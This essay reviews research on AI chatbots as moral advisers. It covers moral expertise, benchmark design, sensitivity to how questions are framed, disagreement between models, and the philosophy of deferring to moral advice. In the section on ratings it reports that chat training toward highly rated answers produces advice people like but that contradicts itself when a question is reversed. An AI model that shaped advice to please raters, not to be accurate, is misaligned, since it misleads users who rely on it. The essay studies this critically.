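Many users may credit a chatbot with moral agency whatever philosophers conclude. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, most of them students and two thirds aged 18 to 20. They read about dilemmas involving issues such as abortion, sexual consent and conflicts between religion and personal choices, and imagined asking a chatbot for advice. They then rated how human-like, lively, intelligent and likeable chatbots seemed. They also rated chatbots' "agency", meaning how far they act on their own intentions, and "morality", meaning how far they can tell right from wrong.

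Liveliness had the strongest link with perceived agency. With the other features held constant, people who rated chatbots one standard deviation higher on liveliness rated them about a third of a standard deviation higher on agency. For human-likeness, the increase was 0.15 standard deviations. Perceived agency was directly linked to perceived morality (0.28), but liveliness and human-likeness were not. Intelligence (0.20) and likeability (0.21) were also directly linked to perceived morality, but had no significant link with agency. All these effects were small. Together, the ratings explained 21% of the variation in perceived agency and 31% in perceived morality.

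Liew and colleagues suggest that users attribute morality to a chatbot only after seeing it as an agent. Their own results count against this, since people who found chatbots intelligent or likeable rated them as more moral but not as more agent-like. The survey also can't establish causation. Participants didn't talk to a chatbot during it and gave all their ratings at one time, so those who already thought chatbots moral may have rated them as livelier for that reason.

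None of these ratings is evidence that a chatbot is an agent. A company can make its chatbot livelier and friendlier by changing a few lines of its instructions, without giving it any commitments or improving how it weighs Adam's reasons. Unlike friendliness, intelligence is at least relevant to how good the advice is. Warmth and liveliness encourage people to take a chatbot's word for things, even though there may be no agent vouching for what it says.

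### Which advice needs an agent behind it

Adam can get facts, arguments, objections, questions and predictions from a source that isn't a moral agent, as long as he can check them or has good evidence that the source is reliable. Premise 1 of Sparrow's argument already exempts the information that advice contains, and it should exempt reasons too, so it is true of less advice than Sparrow suggests. Reasons can move Adam as well as inform him, and the question about Zack's wife might keep him awake all night whether a person or a machine asked it.

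A recommendation given without reasons is a harder case. Adam could treat it as evidence if the machine had a good record on cases like his, but there is no neutral way to compile such a record for moral questions on which competent people disagree. Whether he should defer to such evidence, forming a moral belief without judging the reasons himself, is a separate question. Without a good record, he needs a person who will vouch for the recommendation and answer for it, and a person can do that even if the machine is not an agent.

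Some advice does need an agent, because the adviser offers her own experience and commitment. The doctor whose patient refuses dialysis might ask a chatbot what he has overlooked. He might also ask an older colleague who once accepted a similar refusal and watched the patient die. She can tell him what that was like and promise to defend his decision if the family complains. A chatbot could generate the same sentences, but its account of the experience would be false, and nobody would have made the promise.

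## How well machines reason about ethics

A chatbot can give the dialysis doctor a good argument without being an agent, but it may also give him a bad one, and he would like to know which to expect. He could ask whether a human adviser was an expert. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on what people ought to do, and the doubters' reasons also make it hard to test how well machines reason about ethics.

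### What a moral expert would be

Peter Singer, then a lecturer at Oxford, argued in *Moral experts* (1972) that moral philosophers should be better than most people at working through hard moral questions. This involves gathering facts, picking out the ones that matter, combining them with moral principles and watching for bias towards one's own interests. Singer thought philosophers had an advantage because they have practice at spotting bad arguments, know moral concepts and can think about such questions full time, though he didn't claim that they are always right. Many English-speaking philosophers at the time thought it wasn't their job to tell people what was right.

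Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it. People can stop caring about the difference, but they don't forget it as they might forget a phone number. On this view, honesty isn't a form of expertise. Singer replied that caring is essential but not enough, since plenty of well-meaning people have been badly mistaken. The dialysis doctor, for example, cares about his patient but still doesn't know whether to raise the subject again.

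Philosophers also disagree about ethics, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell which of them are experts. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects both points as grounds for scepticism, although he has other reasons for denying that philosophers are moral experts. Lohmar counts anyone whose moral judgments are more reliable than average as an expert. Such experts could disagree often and still be worth consulting. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) has a much stricter standard. It requires knowledge of the correct or best moral theory, which nobody could show they had. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* denies that a clinical ethicist's competence depends on settling such theoretical disputes, and describes a department whose members hold different theories.

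Even on Lohmar's definition, somebody has to measure reliability. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but moral advice has no equivalent. We could look at how people's lives go after they take the advice. If Jason apologises and the family makes up, that is some evidence that the advice was good. But the family might also have made up if a chatbot had told him to invent a story about a broken washing machine. To count that outcome as a success, somebody has to judge that making up justified the lie.

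### Matching people's verdicts

Researchers who test machines' moral judgments need something to check them against, and most have used people's opinions. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that gave a short moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its makers trained it on crowd-workers' judgments and tested how well its verdicts matched theirs.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting moral judgments is different from reasoning well about ethics. They compare Delphi to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. If people tend to think that division always makes a number smaller, the program will give that answer too. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which language models did better than people on a set of ethics questions, but researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording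 a question without changing anything morally relevant.

A model's moral ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still differ from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study comparing two old OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect. The models similarly rated bad acts as worse than people did and good acts as better.

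Matching is still the usual test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. They looked at which abilities the researchers tested and how they scored the results:

| Feature of the evaluation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 75% |
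| Asked for justifications | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 41% |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 39% |
| Tested whether models weigh the morally relevant features | 33% |
| Tested whether users can steer models between ethical views | 19% |
| Tested whether models know when they need more information | 4% |

All but one of the papers tested verdicts, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict. For a doctor who plans to repeat those reasons to a patient, this may matter less than it seems, because he can assess them without knowing how the model produced them. It matters more if he wants to predict what the model will recommend in the next case.

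### Reasonable answers in place of correct ones

Some critics of crowd-sourced answers object that crowd-workers don't represent the people a system will affect, which a better sample would fix. Snoswell and colleagues raise the more basic objection that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so there is no correct answer for a model to match. Researchers can combine people's judgments into a single answer, but different methods give different answers, and the result may be inconsistent.

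Suppose three ethicists agree that the doctor should accept the woman's refusal only if she understands her illness and isn't depressed. One thinks she meets both conditions and would accept the refusal. Another thinks she understands but is depressed, and the third thinks she isn't depressed but doesn't understand, so both would reject it. Majorities of two to one therefore hold that she understands, that she isn't depressed, and that the doctor should not accept her refusal. A model would have to contradict itself to match all the answers in a benchmark built from these majorities.

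Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether machines are reasonable, which is what we expect of each other in a society where people disagree. A reasonable advisor gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. People can predict such an advisor and cooperate with it even when they don't share its views. It should also be steerable, so that a Catholic hospital and a secular one could each get advice that fits its own outlook, within the same limits.

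This standard brings testing closer to the reasons account of justification, whereas scoring a model's accuracy suits the outcome account. It still needs an answer key, since somebody has to decide which verdicts are unreasonable, but agreeing on that key is much easier. People who disagree about how often the doctor may raise dialysis again will nearly all agree that he may not sedate the woman and start treatment. But a model would pass with either "accept her refusal" or "try once more", because both fall within the reasonable range. The doctor needs help choosing between them, and the quality of the reasons matters more for that choice than the verdict does.

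### Noticing what matters

In nearly all the surveyed papers, researchers gave models short cases containing the morally relevant facts and little else. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. In practice, the doctor has to pick out the one line about the woman's brother from forty pages of notes.

Kilov and colleagues tested how much this packaging helps. They gave 12 cases from earlier papers to six models, all now old: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human response to each case. Then 590 other people compared the responses two at a time without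 being told their source. On each of the five tasks, every model did at least as well as the humans. GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features, and its score implies it would beat the human response in about 58% of comparisons.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases with the morally loaded language removed. This time, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying the features that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an implied win rate of about 41%. The other three models matched the public on this task, and all six matched it at explaining why the features mattered and reaching a conclusion.

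The two experiments differed in more than how the cases were presented. The second used different cases, which GPT-4o had helped rewrite, and its raters were mostly British, while those in the first were mostly North American. The losses were also modest, but they were largest where one would expect, in noticing and weighting.

Kilov and colleagues also included responses from professional philosophers in the second experiment, and the raters judged them no better than the public's. Singer may have been wrong to think philosophers have special skill, or the philosophers' answers may have been better in ways that untrained raters couldn't see. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to the models' scores, which came from similar raters.

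*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, by Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), describes a case in which rewording a question reversed a model's answer. Rachel, who is nine, breaks her elbow at school, and a teacher takes her to hospital. She needs surgery, but it isn't urgent. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Google's Gemini 1.5 answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question, and the new version asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini answered no, because her parents had to consent. The rewording improved the answer by mentioning consent, which a good advisor should have raised without prompting.

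### Grading the reasoning itself

*MOREBENCH*, a benchmark released in October 2025, grades responses with a checklist instead of an answer key. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. For each one, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). In Jason's case, a criterion might award points for considering how much work his sister-in-law had done. A response can score well whichever conclusion it reaches. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong essays for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two groups of essays scored almost the same.

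The researchers tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They mainly graded the "thinking traces" that models generate before answering. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what was relevant and 48% of those about logic, which covered how well a model weighed conflicting considerations. Scores on popular tests of maths, coding and general reasoning did not predict these results.

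Some of the rankings are odd. Alibaba's Qwen3 models did best, scoring about 65% on logic, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27%. Small models often beat larger ones from the same company, probably because they wrote longer traces and so had more chances to satisfy a criterion. Companies such as OpenAI also tend to release only a summary of the trace, while the full trace is available for models like Qwen3, so a low score may reflect a short summary more than poor reasoning. Another language model graded the traces, and it agreed only fairly well with human experts.

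Another 150 cases tested steerability by telling models to reason within a particular moral theory. The models averaged 66% for Kant's ethics, 65% for utilitarianism and 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. Scores varied much more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28% and the largest Qwen3 model scored 75%. Someone who wanted Aristotelian advice would have got very different help depending on the model, and might not have known enough about Aristotle to recognize a poor answer.

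Stronger models have replaced all of these since 2025, so the scores are probably lower than current models would get. It is unclear how much the newest models have improved on these tests. Better models also do not fix the weaknesses in the measures.

### The same question in different words

A good advisor shouldn't change its advice because of how someone phrases the question. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for this. In 404 Media's example of the method, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Most people who say no when asked whether they would leave the call to help would say yes if asked whether they would stay on it. The models tended to say no to both questions.

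Cheung and colleagues found this lean towards "no" in most of the models but not in people. The models also preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. Both biases appeared again in everyday quarrels adapted from Reddit, which are similar to Jason's. So Jason might have got the answer "no" whether he asked "Should I apologise?" or "Should I let it go?"

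The biases seem to come from how companies turn a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases in the version trained for chat, but not in the raw model or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told PsyPost that training chatbots towards what companies and users consider good behaviour had introduced the biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

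Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up, because the layout of the question had influenced the answers.

A model can give different answers to the same moral question even when the wording stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports on 1,000 identical requests to GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would save five people but kill one. The model said to pull the lever 41.5% of the time and not to pull it 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. At those rates, someone who asked twice had about a one in four chance of getting one yes and one no. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it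 answers, said yes 99.2% of the time, which makes it far more consistent but not necessarily correct.

### What high ratings show

People often rate machines' moral advice highly. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates, who are a weak comparison group.

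*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. Nine hundred people rated both sets of advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. These ratings measure perceived expertise, but The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, presented them as a finding about reasoning.

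Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of Appiah's columns. They used 20 columns published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested, and gave it a sample of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would matter less. They also recruited 18 people with professional experience of ethics, including academics, pastors and a rabbi, of whom 17 responded. Overall, the raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in that comparison, too few to establish a preference either way.

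*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) tested whether people could tell a machine's moral judgments from a human's. Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, which were long obsolete when the results came out, gave verdicts and justifications for 60 scenarios. Another 153 people guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer, and received a small payment for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time about the older model and 71% about the newer one.

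Raters agreed more with the newer model than with the human writers in scenarios that would require harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. This may have had little to do with the model's reasoning. It endorsed such sacrifices less often than the human writers did, and raters tended to dislike cost-benefit arguments, so it may have just given the popular verdict more often. Raters also tended to agree less with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. Typos and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses, so a program could perhaps pass as human by making spelling mistakes, without reasoning any better about ethics.

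Sound advice and merely persuasive advice can earn the same score. Two replies to the dialysis doctor could both be clear and kind, even if one correctly described what competent patients may refuse and the other was confidently wrong about it. A rater who didn't know the law would mark them alike. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's advantage in their experiment to its style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the style, but their raters could still have favoured advice that merely sounded wise over advice that was actually wise.

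Training makes the difficulty worse because companies commonly train chatbots partly to give answers that people rate highly. Cheung and colleagues' results show that this training can produce answers that people like but that contradict each other when the question is reversed. Even an expert rater can't detect the contradiction if she sees only one version of the question.

High ratings make it unlikely that the advice is obviously bad, and ratings from clergy and academics who find it as useful as a well-known ethicist's are better evidence than the approval of strangers online. But neither high ratings nor METHAD's agreement with ethicists can give a machine the kind of proven record that would let the doctor follow a recommendation without understanding it.

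### When models disagree

Doctors who consult a chatbot usually consult only one, often the one their hospital has bought. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) examined how much the choice of chatbot matters. They wrote 60 short dilemmas in medical ethics and presented each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. The models had to answer yes or no to a proposed action. The researchers set no correct answers, so they measured only how much the models agreed.

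The five models disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. That overstates the disagreement among capable models, because in 13 of those cases the only dissenter was Llama-3-8B, which nearly always said no. The other four models were divided in the remaining 14 cases, about a quarter of the total. Individual models usually gave the same answer each of the three times they were asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every case it answered, and DeepSeek-R1, the least consistent, did so in 85%. Asking one model repeatedly would therefore have revealed little of the disagreement between models.

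Some of these disagreements may come from the format. The typical scenario was 18 words long, so models had to fill in the missing details. Two doctors might disagree about a case described in 18 words but agree after reading the patient's notes. But models can also differ in their values. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas that involved characteristics such as race or gender. All nine showed biases, but they did not all favour the same groups, and open-source models leaned more strongly towards marginalised groups.

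The obvious remedy is to consult several models. If they disagree, that suggests the question is contested or the doctor has left something out, and he can compare the reasons on each side. Agreement is harder to interpret. Mugu and colleagues gave 44 cases about patient autonomy to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and five physicians, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians agreed with each other at 0.77 and the models at 0.73, but agreement between each model and the physicians' majority ranged only from 0 to 0.32. When the three models gave the same answer, they could easily have shared a mistake, as Gemini's answer about Rachel suggests, though the physicians could have shared one too.

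Agreement with the physicians rose to between 0.73 and 0.82 after the researchers reworked their prompts. But they tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases, so the improvement mainly shows that people can get a model to give the answers they already want.

Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the explanations in seven of the cases where all five models said no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. A doctor who counted only the answers in those two cases would have wrongly assumed that all five models gave the same argument.

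A doctor can still learn something from a single model. If it reminds him to ask why the woman thinks she doesn't need dialysis, it doesn't matter that another model would have recommended something else. The disagreement matters when he relies on the model's recommendation, because in about a quarter of Mitsuyama and colleagues' cases, a different leading model would have given the opposite answer. If his only explanation to the patient is that the model recommended the decision, she can fairly ask why the hospital chose that model.

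## Acting on moral advice one does not understand

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines the kind of machine the dialysis doctor lacks, an app that answers moral questions as dependably as Google Maps gives directions. Someone who wants a steak but worries about the animal's suffering can type in the question and get the answer. Howell sees nothing wrong with relying on his phone to find his way around New York, but he thinks there would be something wrong with relying on Google Morals, and he tries to work out what.

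He assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that some people know many of them, so he can't explain the difference by saying the app has nothing to be right about. He also accepts that people should sometimes defer. Small children have to, and sociopaths and people in emergencies should. He claims only that reaching the same belief without deferring would have been better. In the same way, a Phillips screwdriver may be better for a job even if someone with only a flathead is right to use it.

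### Why moral answers seem different from directions

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton University, wrote about this contrast in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and explained it in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Nobody finds it odd when a driver turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction. But it does seem odd if a man has looked at all the evidence about factory farming and thinks eating meat is fine, yet tells people he is a vegetarian because his wife says meat is immoral.

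McGrath calls the vegetarian's deference pure, because he has the same facts as his wife and trusts her moral judgment over his own. It would be impure if she knew more about farms. Students likewise defer impurely when they trust a historian about which Nazi was the worst, because the historian knows what each one did. McGrath also sees nothing strange in asking someone else because one is exhausted or has a stake in the quarrel.

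The puzzle is that if there are objective moral truths, some people should be better placed than others to find them, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to a physicist. McGrath thinks moral knowledge can pass from one person to another like any other knowledge, and that the special difficulty is identifying the experts. The puzzle could be taken to show that there are no objective moral truths, but she does not draw that conclusion.

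A reliable Google Morals would remove that difficulty, but Howell thinks the oddness would remain. He imagines losing his memory and then finding out what he used to believe. If he had believed his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again, but it would be strange to readopt a belief that abortion is wrong just because he once held it. He has no reason to suspect his former self of lying or of being a worse judge than he is now, so doubts about the source can't be the whole explanation.

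Howell also distinguishes two kinds of moral deference. In derivative deference, someone takes another's word for what her own values imply, as the users of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would. In foundational deference, she takes on a value she didn't have before. Howell finds derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference much more so. The doctor at the bedside is closer to derivative deference, because he already cares about the woman's life and her right to refuse, and lacks only a way to settle the conflict between them.

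The case against deferring to a reliable machine combines several people's arguments, and goes roughly like this:

1. A good person does what is right because of what makes it right, and has the feelings and motives to match.
2. Someone who takes a moral answer on trust doesn't grasp what makes it right.
3. Nor does trust supply the feelings and motives.
4. Taking directions on trust involves neither loss.
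5. So taking moral answers on trust falls short in a way that taking directions doesn't, even if the source is reliable.

### Hills on moral understanding

The main support for premise 2 comes from Alison Hills, whose overview of the debate, *Moral Testimony* (2013), describes moral understanding as a grasp of why something is right or wrong, which consists of six abilities. Suppose the doctor should raise dialysis again because the woman's refusal rests on a misunderstanding. If he understands why he should, he can follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. He can conclude from her misunderstanding that he should raise dialysis again, and he can reach the right conclusion about another patient whose confusion is slightly different. He can also give the correct explanation for either patient when he is told only the verdict.

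A doctor who has only the oracle's advice to "try again" may know what to do but have none of these abilities. If the next patient refuses because of a rumour she read online, he has to ask the oracle again.

Hills gives two reasons why this matters besides its use in new cases. The first concerns the credit people deserve for their actions. Kant thought that a shopkeeper's act of giving the right change had moral worth only if he did it out of duty rather than self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives the right change only because somebody told him to. On her view he does the right thing, but his act lacks moral worth because he didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right. The second reason is that a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly, not through someone else's response to them.

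Howell objects to the claim about the shopkeeper with an example of two children who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally's reason seems to be the right one, even though she learned it from the priest. This is a fair point, but "because it's wrong" is a thin reason. Someone who tells the truth because the other person is relying on her has a better reason, and Sally may not have it.

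Hills also reports an objection from Julia Markovits. My doctor's advice to take a medicine gives me good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason, I surely do the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that the doctor responds to the evidence that the medicine works, while I respond only to the doctor's advice. That seems right about who deserves the credit, but a patient who wants to get better has little reason to care about the difference.

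Howell's more serious objection is that understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for what deferrers lack. He describes Sam, who has written one brilliant dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam asks Google Morals which theory is true, gets the answer "utilitarianism", and concludes that he should cut up one healthy man to save five others. If utilitarianism is true, Sam has all six of Hills's abilities, yet something still seems wrong with him. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, whom most people would rather have as a neighbour. She reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, although she is bad at explaining herself and can't follow sophisticated moral arguments.

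### Howell on character

Howell's own explanation concerns character. Someone with a virtue such as generosity is disposed to give, believes that giving is right, and feels good about it, and these reinforce one another. A belief taken on trust isn't connected to such dispositions and feelings. Howell compares it to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, which you may believe without wanting to hear the opera. Similarly, someone may learn from Google Morals that strangers' basic needs matter as much as her own and feel no inclination to give them anything. Because she doesn't know why this is true, she may also miss conflicts with her other beliefs, and other people will find it hard to predict what she will praise or blame.

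Hills replies that a belief can be disconnected from a person's other beliefs and feelings however she came to hold it. Someone may "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else she thinks, or see that she should help the needy but not care very much. Trusting a good source might also be a first step toward understanding and feeling.

Sliwa's *Changing Minds and Hearts* argues directly against premise 3. In Sliwa's example, Sara has given up a consulting job to look after two toddlers. By evening she is exhausted, resents her husband's demands for attention, and feels guilty about resenting them. A friend points out that Sara, like her husband, works all day. Sara then starts to notice how much she does, sees that it deserves recognition, and stops feeling guilty. Sliwa calls this hermeneutical advice, meaning advice that helps people make sense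 of their situation, and argues that it passes on a whole way of seeing things, including the feelings that go with it.

The example is convincing, but it supports the case only for advisors that say something about the situation. Sara's friend mentioned the childcare, the housework and the emotional labour. If an oracle had told Sara only that her resentment was justified, she would probably have gone on feeling guilty.

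Howell's conclusion is also milder than his title suggests. He finds fault in the person who defers, who either lacked some virtue beforehand or misses a chance to develop it. He does not object to the act of deferring or to what people do as a result. On this view, a doctor who follows Google Morals and tries again may treat the woman exactly as he should.

### Ordinary advice and the risk of doing wrong

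Sliwa (2012) thinks, in *In defense of moral testimony*, that the critics have drawn their conclusion from peculiar examples. People rely on each other's moral judgment all the time. A couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents for more money. A journalist leaving for a war zone asks whether keeping her destination from her family would be lying. A girl asks whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. They ask because their own interests may distort their judgment, or because someone else is better at telling such things apart, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

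Hills accepts moral advice when the listener weighs it critically, and objects only when the listener simply believes it. Sliwa answers that a biased person perhaps shouldn't weigh it. If the couple reopen the question after their friend has said no, their wish for a bigger wedding could sway their decision again.

Sliwa then explains the peculiar examples in other ways. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer. Given that he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. A woman who becomes a vegetarian on a friend's word makes a different mistake. She relies on one friend about a question on which thoughtful people disagree, and another friend would have told her the opposite. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet would make the same mistake if he believed whichever expert he happened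 to ask. Someone who always consults her mother so that she can blame her later isn't really seeking advice.

These explanations cover many of the cases, but not Howell's amnesiac or Sam. Sliwa's point about controversy also limits what the doctor may take on trust, since people disagree about how much persuasion is too much.

David Enoch defends deference by appealing to the interests of the people a decision may harm. *Moral Deference* argues that, other things being equal, we must minimise the risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. The doctor may want to work the matter out for himself, but if this makes him more likely to wrong the woman, he is indulging himself while she bears the risk. The value of understanding doesn't give him a reason to ignore the oracle either, since turning it off doesn't help him understand the case any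 better. As the blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) observes, relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but that doesn't make it better to disregard reliable testimony.

Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy, and explains this by what moral emotions respond to. A caring doctor responds to the woman's fear and confusion, but a doctor who has only a verdict can respond only to the fact that some option is wrong. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in moral matters, not just about experts. An oracle's success rate is an example of such evidence.

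Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, accepts that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks it matters how long the deference lasts. If you tell me where arctic foxes live, I can keep believing it on your word for twenty years. But something has gone wrong if you tell me that hunting them to extinction is wrong and, twenty years later, my only reason for believing it is still that you told me. Knutzen infers a presumption in favour of thinking for oneself, which urgency or a lack of ability can override. This seems the most reasonable position. A junior doctor at three in the morning may follow the oracle about a refusal, but a hospital where nobody has thought about refusals since the system was installed has much less excuse.

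### Passing on a belief or pointing to its reasons

Hills's later paper *Moral testimony* (2019) distinguishes two ways of teaching. Transmission gives the learner a second-hand belief, while propagation leads the learner to first-hand knowledge. If a machine tells the doctor to try again and he accepts this, it has transmitted a belief. If it instead points out that the woman says she wants to live, and that her refusal defeats this aim unless she is right about her kidneys, the doctor may see for himself why he should try again.

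If he later learned that the machine was faulty, he would lose a transmitted belief, or at least his grounds for it, but he would keep one that he now holds because of what she wants. Howell counts a belief as deferential only if someone else's belief sustains it, so on his definition the second doctor isn't deferring, even though the machine prompted him. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* likewise argues that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential.

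Some advice falls in between, as when the machine adds "because she misunderstands her illness" and the doctor takes that on trust too. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can pass on moral reasons as well as verdicts, and that people can then act for those reasons. Hills agrees that people can learn reasons this way but denies that they can then act for them as someone with understanding does. The doctor could repeat the reason to the woman. But if she replied that she has a right to be mistaken, he might not know how to answer, because he does not understand why her misunderstanding should count for more than her refusal.

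### When an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

A doctor who has the advice of a better judge may wonder how much his own view should count. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive preempts, or replaces, the reasons it depends on. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, she weighs the reasons on each side. If they then add her ruling to those reasons and weigh everything again, they count the same reasons twice and defeat the purpose of asking her. Linda Zagzebski later applied this idea to belief.

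Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the corresponding view of machines AI preemptionism. On this view, when a system is reliable and better placed than its user on some subject, the user must replace their own reasons for a belief with the system's output. The argument for this is that if the system has the better track record, any compromise between its view and the user's will make the user wrong more often than full deference would.

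Lange rejects this view because even a very good system can miss something that the user knows, and the user may assume from its success that it has already taken his reasons into account. Machines also give fewer signs of failure than people, who hesitate or contradict themselves. And a user who follows an opaque system has to give up his own reasons without getting others to replace them.

Lange's alternative is that the output should count as one reason among the user's others, which is a total-evidence view. In practice, the user defers unless at least one of four conditions holds:

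- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange wrote about expert judgment in general, with examples such as medical imaging, and thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference. On a moral question that competent people dispute, the validation condition alone might always rule out deference. The rule is also closer to preemption than the talk of weighing suggests, since the user defers when none of the four conditions holds. A calculation shows why deferring can be sensible.

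### A worked example with two options

Suppose that in each of 100 cases the doctor can either accept a refusal or try again, and exactly one of these is right. On his own, the doctor chooses correctly in 70 cases, and the advisor chooses correctly in 80. Their errors are independent, so the advisor is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong. Both are right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) and both are wrong in 6 (0.3 × 0.2 × 100). They therefore agree in 62 cases, and are right in about 90% of those (56 of 62). They disagree in the other 38, and the advisor is right in about 63% of those (24 of 38).

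If the doctor knows only the two verdicts, he will be right most often by always following the advisor. His choice matters only when they disagree, and then the advisor is more likely to be right. If he sided with himself in a random half of the disagreements, he would be right in 75 cases instead of 80.

To do better, he has to know something about when the advisor is wrong. Overriding it helps only if he is right in more than half the cases where he does so. Suppose he feels sure in half of all cases and is right in 90% of those, and guesses in the rest. If he trusts himself when he feels sure and the advisor when he doesn't, he will be right in 85% of all cases. But this works only if his confidence is a good guide. If he were right in only 75% of the cases where he felt sure, he would do worse this way than by always following the advisor.

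The doctor may also have information that the advisor lacks, such as what the woman said about her brother after the notes were written. This is Lange's last condition, and it is probably the best reason a doctor at the bedside has for overriding a machine.

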